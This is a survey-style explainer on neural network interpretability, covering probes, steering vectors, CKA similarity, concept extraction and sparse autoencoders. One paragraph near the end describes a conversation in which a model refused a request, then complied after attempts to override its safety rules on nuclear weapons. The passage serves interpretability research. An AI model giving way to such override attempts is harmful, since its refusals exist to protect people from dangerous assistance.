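The four activations lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates between A and B along it. No linear probe can separate A from B in the second position, because a single boundary cuts the line only once. The network can still recover both tokens. The larger number identifies the first token, and once the network subtracts that token, the remainder identifies the second. Csordás and colleagues compare the arrangement to the layers of an onion.

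Magnitude coding was the only solution found in networks with 48 or 64 hidden units. Networks with 128 or more gave each position its own set of directions, as the hypothesis predicts. This fits the idea that magnitude coding saves space, which a large language model may rarely need to do. The networks were also recurrent rather than transformers, so although the result refutes the claim that a concept is always a straight direction, it doesn't show how common magnitude codes are in current models.

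### One vector that steers four tasks

Hewitt (2026) looked for counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis in ordinary language models with ordinary steering goals. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports two. In one experiment, a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. At one length it might make responses negative in tone, while at another it produced a different behaviour and did not affect the tone. This contradicts the claim that a vector's length represents a concept's intensity. In the other experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one, which contradicts the claim that concepts combine by addition.

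Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusted each one to make the desired responses more likely while a penalty limited other changes to the model's predictions. Unlike a CAV, the vectors were not derived from examples of a concept.

A few neurons are enough to make a network respond to one length and ignore others. If x is the length along some direction, three neurons in a later layer can compute

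ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is below 1 or above 3. Four such groups, each set to respond to a different length, could trigger four behaviours from one direction. Hewitt's models may work differently, but nothing in their design rules this out. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) outputs 0 when one of a and b is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that later parts of the model respond nonlinearly. The effects of steering therefore need not add up, even though each part adds its output to the stream.

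One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, and a large enough search may find behaviour that ordinary text never triggers. Makelov and colleagues raised a similar worry about DAS. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer the model better than differences between averages. Anyone who considers some vectors more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes these cases.

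That demand is fair, and part of it can be tested. Researchers could record how far activations from ordinary text extend along Hewitt's vector, and check whether the four lengths occur when the model does the four tasks on its own. If they do, the model itself uses length to tell the tasks apart. If they never occur, the experiments show a lot about steering but little about how the model represents concepts. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity as a general rule.

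The argument that circles and curves are still linearly readable therefore supports probing more than steering. A probe used as an alarm needs only a boundary that holds on new inputs, while steering also needs the later layers to respond in proportion to the strength of the added vector. The usual strength setting may also be too simple, because adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of the activation. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* proposes controlling the two separately. Testing a politeness vector and a brevity vector at one strength each doesn't show what either will do at twice that strength, or what both will do together.

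## What do the different layers do?

Researchers study what a layer does in two main ways. They can train the same kind of probe on every layer and plot its accuracy, which shows where a chosen concept becomes easy to read from the activations. They can also compare whole layers without choosing a concept, by checking whether inputs that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in another.

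### The same probe at every depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained a linear probe after each of its 16 blocks to predict the same classes. A probe trained on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

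The error falls because the class becomes easier for a linear probe to read from one layer to the next. The layers don't add information about the picture, since each works only from the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes in its file. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Training directly optimizes the linear separability of the classes only at the last layer, so the steady improvement before that is a by-product.

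Some of the improvement in probe accuracy in deeper layers can occur without training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. A plot of accuracy by depth should therefore include the same measurements from an untrained network for comparison.

### Grammar and meaning in BERT

Older language software often worked in stages: it labelled parts of speech, then analysed the grammar, and only then worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They suspected that a single layer might hold only part of the relevant information, so they gave each probe a weighted mixture of one layer and all the layers below it. A layer's gain is the improvement in the probe's score when that layer joins the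 mixture. They then calculated

expected layer = sum of (layer number × gain) ÷ sum of gains

Suppose a probe scores 70 from the word vectors alone, then 80, 85 and 86 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 10, 5 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 16, or about 1.4.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying "toronto" as the one being "smoked".

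Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this result along with another from 2019, in which Jawahar and colleagues had probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT separately. Jawahar and colleagues had concluded that surface information is at the bottom, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Their probes did best at these layers:

| Kind of task | Best layer for each task |
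|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, which words occur 4 |
| Grammar | Depth of the parse tree 6, main phrases 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Meaning | Number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, out-of-place word 12 |

The surface tasks peak earliest, but all the grammar tasks and four of the five meaning tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. The peaks are also shallow. For tense, accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. Even the grouping of tasks is doubtful, since Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number, which are grouped with the meaning tasks, arguably belong to grammar.

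Niu and colleagues object to Tenney and colleagues' use of an average, the expected layer. A task that gains equally from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, so it appears to come later than a task that BERT resolves entirely at layer 5, even though the first task's gains begin at layer 1. The tasks most concerned with meaning were the ones whose gains were spread widely across layers. Across the eight tasks, the traditional order had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer, but it correlated almost as strongly with how concentrated the gains were (−0.87). Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit equally well with BERT handling all these kinds of information in parallel throughout its layers.

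They also built a probe that chooses which layers and tokens to rely on for each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The layers it relied on varied with the sentence and the seed, but the tokens were much more stable. For tense, for example, it relied on the verb or its ending. The evidence still supports the claim that surface information comes early in BERT, but there isn't good evidence that grammar comes before meaning.

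### The middle layers of language models

In ResNet-50, the last block gave the best probe. Skean, Arefin and colleagues found a different pattern in language models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT (*Layer by Layer*, 2025). They used each layer's activations as a summary of a text and tested these summaries on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one. The average advantage was 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A likely reason is that the last layers specialise in the model's training task, such as predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens also gives sensible words only in a band of layers.

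Skean and colleagues also measured how widely a prompt's token vectors spread out. They calculated the share p of the vectors' total squared length that lies along each main direction, then the entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction, and log 8, about 2.1, if they spread evenly over eight. In Pythia, which predicts each token from the earlier ones, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. They suggest that these layers discard noise while keeping what matters. BERT, which processes the whole sentence at once, showed little of this compression, yet its middle layers also beat its last, so compression can't fully explain why middle layers do better.

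Four of the five image transformers that Skean and colleagues tested improved all the way to the last layer. The exception, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text, and it did best in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues infer that the training task matters more than whether the input is text or images. The comparison supports this, but the evidence is thin because only one of the image models was trained this way.

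### Comparing layers without a concept

Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because training from different random starting weights gives the neurons different roles. Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brains and developed representational similarity analysis to solve it. A researcher shows both systems the same inputs, calculates how similar each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, and compares the two tables of similarities.

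Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the version that most researchers now use for neural networks, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each layer's activations form a table, X or Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting each neuron's average from its column, the researcher takes the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives the similarity tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

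CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ ÷ (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables.

Three inputs are enough to show which differences CKA ignores:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
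|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 2) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, −2) |
| Car | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) | (−2, 0) |

Network B is network A after a rotation of the activation space. In both networks, the dot product of the cat and the dog is 0, and the dot product of either animal with the car is −2. The dot product of each input with itself is 2 for the cat, 2 for the dog and 4 for the car. The two similarity tables are therefore identical, and CKA is 1. In network C, the second neuron's activations are twice as large as in A, which changes the dot products and lowers CKA between A and C to 52 ÷ √(40 × 100), or about 0.82.

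Kornblith and colleagues chose to ignore rotations but not stretching because a measure that ignores every reversible linear change gives the same result for all layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. But ignoring rotations hides differences between individual neurons. The first neuron in network A separates the car from the animals, while no single neuron in B does this cleanly, yet the CKA between the two networks is 1. CKA would also stay at 1 under the rotation that Bau and colleagues used, which left far fewer neurons matching a concept.

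A similarity score does not identify any concept. The score of 1 means that A and B arrange the three inputs in the same way, but they might separate the car from the animals by its wheels, its shiny surface or the road behind it.

### Seeds, depth and width

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks with the same design but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and several older measures no more than about 15%. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

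Networks became more similar to each other as they became wider, and the early layers reached high similarity first. Early layers were also similar in networks trained on different sets of images. When the researchers made a network eight times as deep, more than half its layers were very similar to the last layer. The accuracy of linear probes stopped rising less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that those layers added little.

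*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used CKA on a larger scale and found that in very wide or very deep networks, the later layers form a large block with nearly the same representation. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics, so it does not necessarily mean that most of these layers are redundant.

### How a few inputs can move the score

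Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explained mathematically why a few inputs can matter so much. Take a layer's activations for n inputs, copy them, and move one input's activation very far away in the copy. CKA between the original and the copy then approaches

(1 ÷ (n − 1)) × (squared length of the moved activation before the move ÷ average squared length) × √D

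where D is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activations vary. With 10,000 inputs, a moved activation of typical length and a D of 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the 10,000 activations are identical.

Davari and colleagues also shifted the activations for part of the data in one layer of an image classifier. The shift didn't cross the boundaries between classes. The CKA similarity between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to about 0, even though the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Such a shift has no effect on a later layer whose weights are at right angles to it.

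They then retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA scores. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike under CKA, and 85.4% after they made them all look different. They could also make the grid of scores between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree. Retraining did change the hidden layers, so CKA can still be defended as a description of how activations are arranged, but we can't infer what a network does from its CKA scores.

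High CKA scores can also be misleading. The early layers of a trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained network and a network that had memorised random labels, even though the three networks' filters looked very different. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a direction's influence on CKA grows with the square of the variance of activations along it, so CKA can miss a change in a low-variance direction even when later layers depend on that direction.

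Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures, stating which kind of similarity each one captures, and plotting the activations, which would reveal a displaced group. Similarity values can also be unstable when there are too few inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable values, and a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

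### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even between image models and language models. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of the world. Their main evidence was neighbour overlap. For each captioned image, they found the ten images closest to it in an image model and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for better language models. CKA showed a similar trend.

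*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models might score higher without being more alike. First, the CKA of two unrelated layers rises with the number of neurons if the number of inputs stays the same. Second, researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

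To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles gave a threshold τ that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below τ. A CKA of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance affects that measure much less, because two unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours whatever their size. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on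 the distances between them. For example, one model might place a cat, a dog and a car at 0, 1 and 10 along a line, and another at 0, 4 and 9. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, though the distances differ.

The evidence about short distances comes from applying a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours to 1,024 images. This kind of CKA needed 30,000 images to become stable in the 2024 study, so it may have been too noisy here to detect agreement.

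The broader conclusion is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction handles the maximum over layers, so models might still be converging in their overall arrangement. They also point out that neighbour overlap is a much weaker criterion than the full agreement the hypothesis claims. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between the two measures is hard to interpret because they differ in both scope and what they compare. CKA compares distances across the whole set of inputs, while neighbour overlap compares only which inputs are close.

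*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity could come from shared spurious correlations. For example, two models may both place the same two beach photographs close together because they detect beaches, or because they detect only blue above yellow.

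## How are concepts found when nobody has named them in advance?

Probes and CAVs depend on someone choosing a concept and collecting examples of it, so they can't find a concept that nobody thought of. Other methods search a large collection of activations for directions that recur. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs associated with each direction and names it.

### Splitting a table of activations

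Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods all solve versions of one problem. The activations form a table A, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the goal is to write it as

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction, and together these directions make up the dictionary. Each row of U gives the weights with which one input combines them. Suppose the dictionary contains (3, 1) for stripes and (1, 2) for grass:

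| Picture | Weight of stripes | Weight of grass | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | (3, 1) |
| Lawn | 0 | 2 | (2, 4) |
| Zebra on a lawn | 1 | 2 | (5, 5) |

A researcher has only the last column and must recover the dictionary and the weights from it. Many combinations of dictionary and weights fit. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the weights are just the activations again, so they reproduce the table exactly without explaining anything. Each method therefore adds a restriction, which affects the kind of concept it can find. K-means clustering gives each input a single direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder uses a small neural network to calculate the weights and keeps most of them at zero.

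### Clusters of image segments

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used clustering in their method, ACE. They took 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cut each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gave about 7,250 segments per class. They enlarged each segment to the network's input size, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer of Inception V3.

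Ghorbani and colleagues then grouped the segments using k-means with 25 centres in activation space. K-means assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps. They kept the 40 segments closest to each centre, and dropped clusters that had few members or came from only one or a few photographs, such as patches of grass beside a single van. Finally, they used each remaining cluster as the examples for a CAV and ranked the clusters by TCAV score.

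The ranking included concepts that a person might not have tested. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

Thirty people asked to pick the odd segment out of six were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. This shows that the clusters look coherent to people, but not that the network uses them. Better evidence of use comes from an experiment in which Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, even though the pieces no longer formed an object.

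Clustering has to put a segment that shows both stripes and grass in one group or the other. It can also split what people consider one concept. ACE separated wavy, calm and shiny sea into three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently.

### Parts that add up

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used NMF to address the first problem. It also replaced the segments with rectangular crops, because the grey filling could distort the activations, whereas many networks are trained on crops. The crops come from every picture the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, since the goal is to explain the network and not the labels. CRAFT averages each filter's activations over all positions, so grass at the top of a picture counts the same as grass at the bottom.

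ReLU activations are never negative, so CRAFT can look for the U and V that

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

where ‖A − UVᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared errors over the whole table. The algorithm holds U fixed while it improves V, then does the reverse, until neither changes much. Because it can only add directions, never subtract them, each activation becomes a sum of parts, like the zebra on the lawn. The answer is generally not unique, however, and another dictionary may fit as well.

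To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies each weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network on it. The concept's total Sobol index is

average variance of the output when only this concept's multiplier varies ÷ variance when all the multipliers vary

If the class score were 3a + b, where a and b are two concepts' multipliers, a would cause nine times as much variance as b, and their Sobol indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike TCAV scores, Sobol indices cover the whole range from removing a concept to leaving it at full strength. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

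Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept found there can mix several different things. CRAFT can split it into smaller concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the highest weights for that concept and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. When people saw a crop that belonged to both the original group and a smaller one, they thought it fitted the smaller group better about 75% of the time.

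CRAFT can also draw a heat map for each concept in a picture. When a ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon a "shovel", CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts that Fel and colleagues interpreted as dirt and ski pants, both of which appear in pictures of people with shovels. They chose these names by looking at the crops, and someone else might have called the second concept "thick fabric".

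In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues compared the restrictions on ten classes of photographs. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Relative error in the rebuilt activations | Share of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% |

PCA has the smallest error, but it describes every input with every direction. Because it finds directions of variation, it may also overlook a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog. NMF is slightly less accurate, but it uses only some of its directions for each input.

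### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT build a small dictionary for each class of pictures. Language models process text that does not come in classes, and superposition would let them represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn one very large dictionary from billions of activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of weights f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

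f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe, since it takes a dot product with the activation, and b_enc adds a constant to each result. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. The vector b_dec is a fixed starting point that the SAE subtracts at the beginning and adds back at the end. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

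loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes the weights towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, an SAE with more directions than the layer has dimensions could rebuild every activation exactly using arbitrary directions. Keeping the directions at length 1 stops the SAE from reducing the penalty just by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

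Researchers usually call the learned directions "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the network is thought to represent.

Older dictionary methods search for the best weights separately for each activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried in *Towards Monosemanticity* that such methods might be too powerful and find features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE calculates the weights in one step, much as an MLP block would, so a later part of the model could probably recover the same features.

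The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), and a red triangle has the activation (2, 1). An SAE could write this in two ways:

| Directions | Weights | L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24 | 2.24 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild the activation for a red triangle exactly, using either one direction for red triangles or two separate directions for red and triangle. The single direction gives a lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. This is true whether the SAE is penalised for the total strength of its active features or for their number. However, the merged direction takes up an extra place in the SAE's dictionary, because red squares and blue triangles still need their own directions, so merging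 is worthwhile only if red triangles are common enough. Researchers have seen SAEs merge independent features in small artificial models. McDougall and colleagues list whether this also happens in SAEs trained on real language models as an open problem.

### Changes to the basic design

The L1 penalty also makes the weights too small. Suppose a single direction with a weight of 2.24 would rebuild an activation exactly, and λ is 0.4. The loss for a weight f is then (2.24 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest when f is 2.04. Two common variants avoid this by separating how they choose which features are active from how they estimate their strength. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest weights and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their weights.

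If the encoder's results for four features are 2.0, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3 before the last step, the three rules give these weights:

| Rule | Weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 |

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss instead. The first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activation by itself, as must a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The smallest part has to cover everything with few features, so it tends to learn general concepts and leave the details to the rest. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reducing feature absorption as a reason for this design. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a "bird" feature might not activate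 for eagles because the "eagle" feature's direction already includes the direction for birds. As with the red triangle, training for sparsity favors this because it uses one active feature instead of two.

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from the residual stream just before the block, using a few active features, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers are linear, which makes it easier to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. A skip transcoder adds a matrix that maps the input straight to the output, so the features don't have to account for the linear part of the block's computation. A cross-layer transcoder models many MLP blocks together, which helps when the model spreads one feature over several layers.

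### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues made SAEs popular by applying them to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point rubric, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron responded this way. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected if the feature represents Arabic script.

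Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP block's function the dictionary captured by replacing the block's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the block's reduction in the model's loss, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary and a weak sparsity penalty. They caution that the rest may depend on a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more of them.

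Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third at first seemed to follow no rule, but the researchers then found that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a concept that researchers would be unlikely to list in advance. The number of features an SAE finds depends on the size of its dictionary, so it is not a count of the model's concepts.

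In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream in a middle layer. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The results showed that SAEs could find recognisable features in a large model and that some of these features could change its behaviour, but not how well SAEs do this compared with simpler methods.

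### Public dictionaries and whole replies

Few research groups can afford to train SAEs on this scale. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of SAEs and transcoders for the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and four layers of each model also have SAEs with up to a million. The team announced that basic research on tools like SAEs was no longer a priority, though it hoped others would find the tools useful.

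Even a good dictionary produces a lot to read, because an SAE lists features separately for each token. With 128 active features per token, a reply of 351 tokens has about 45,000 feature activations. According to Anthropic, many of these features concern syntax or particular words and have no bearing on safety. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. The whole reply then has about 128 active features. Averaging keeps what the tokens share and cancels much of what varies between them. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0).

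In one reply, the model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues picked this example by hand. The feature may respond to the kind of puzzle rather than to the error, which researchers could check by changing the answer to 88.

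Der and colleagues also ran a broader test on 2,000 turns, using a language model to judge lists of feature labels. Given the labels of the most strongly active per-token features, the model picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time, compared with 74% for turn-averaged features. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one in 80% of cases. Per-token features are therefore better for recognising a text by its distinctive words, while turn-averaged features are better for summarising its overall character.

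They then traced which features had contributed to the end of a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Using turn-averaged features, they traced the ending back to attempts to override safety rules, and from there to nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. Using per-token features, they traced it to chemical names and JSON, a data format, which did not explain the ending.

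### How features get their names

A person can look through the image crops behind 20 concepts, but millions of features have too many passages for people to read. Researchers therefore have a language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a description, such as "legal clauses", as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. The description's score is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those that a model predicts from the description alone. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of such methods, reports that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher.

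Bricken and colleagues had Claude make 540 such predictions for each feature, and it did much better for features than for neurons. To test whether the descriptions also fitted the features' effects, they had Claude judge from a description which tokens a feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test for Gemma Scope 2, in which a model sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Features that were active less often tended to score slightly higher.

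A label can score well because it is tested only on strong activations. The label "Arabic script" fit 98% of tokens when the Arabic feature was highly active, but only 25% when it was barely active. To avoid inflated scores, Bricken and colleagues sampled text from the whole range of activations.

A test can also miss cases where the label applies but the feature does not activate. The Arabic feature often failed to activate on the prefix "al-", which a different feature covered. If the test text contains few such prefixes, these misses will hardly change the score, and someone who uses the feature to detect Arabic will not expect them.

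Most scores also don't measure the feature's effect on the output. One feature in the one-layer model responded mainly to "the" in mathematical writing and made words such as "denominator" more likely. A label that mentioned only "the" in mathematical writing could predict the feature's activations well but omit this effect. Feldhus and Kopf consider it more rigorous to activate the feature artificially and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. They also point out that the predicting model is hard to interpret, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description.

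An SAE can divide the activations differently from the network even when a feature's label gets a perfect score. For example, if the network represents colour and shape separately but the SAE merges "red" and "triangle" into one feature, the label "red triangles" could still predict that feature's activations exactly.

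## Do automatically found features belong to the network or to the method?

An SAE produces a dictionary from whatever activations it receives, and a language model can usually write plausible labels for its features. Finding features with plausible labels is therefore weak evidence about the network. If the features belong to the network, they should change when its weights are scrambled and stay the same when only the SAE's size or random starting weights change, and researchers have tested both predictions.

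### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with every weight replaced by random noise of matching mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "cat" had different vectors.

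For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores seem least informative for large models, which researchers most want to explain.

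One reply is that a random network preserves structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer of random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, so the same features are active and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this in small artificial examples, and also signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were. One feature from an untrained Pythia responded to the word "trainers", which was in the text. If the reply is right, SAEs are not inventing features, but a high score can come from the text alone, without anything the network learned.

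Another reply is that average scores do not reveal the complex features that only trained networks have. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few, such as "small" or "tasks". In the trained networks, the spread grew with depth, and some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

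### Artificial data with known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

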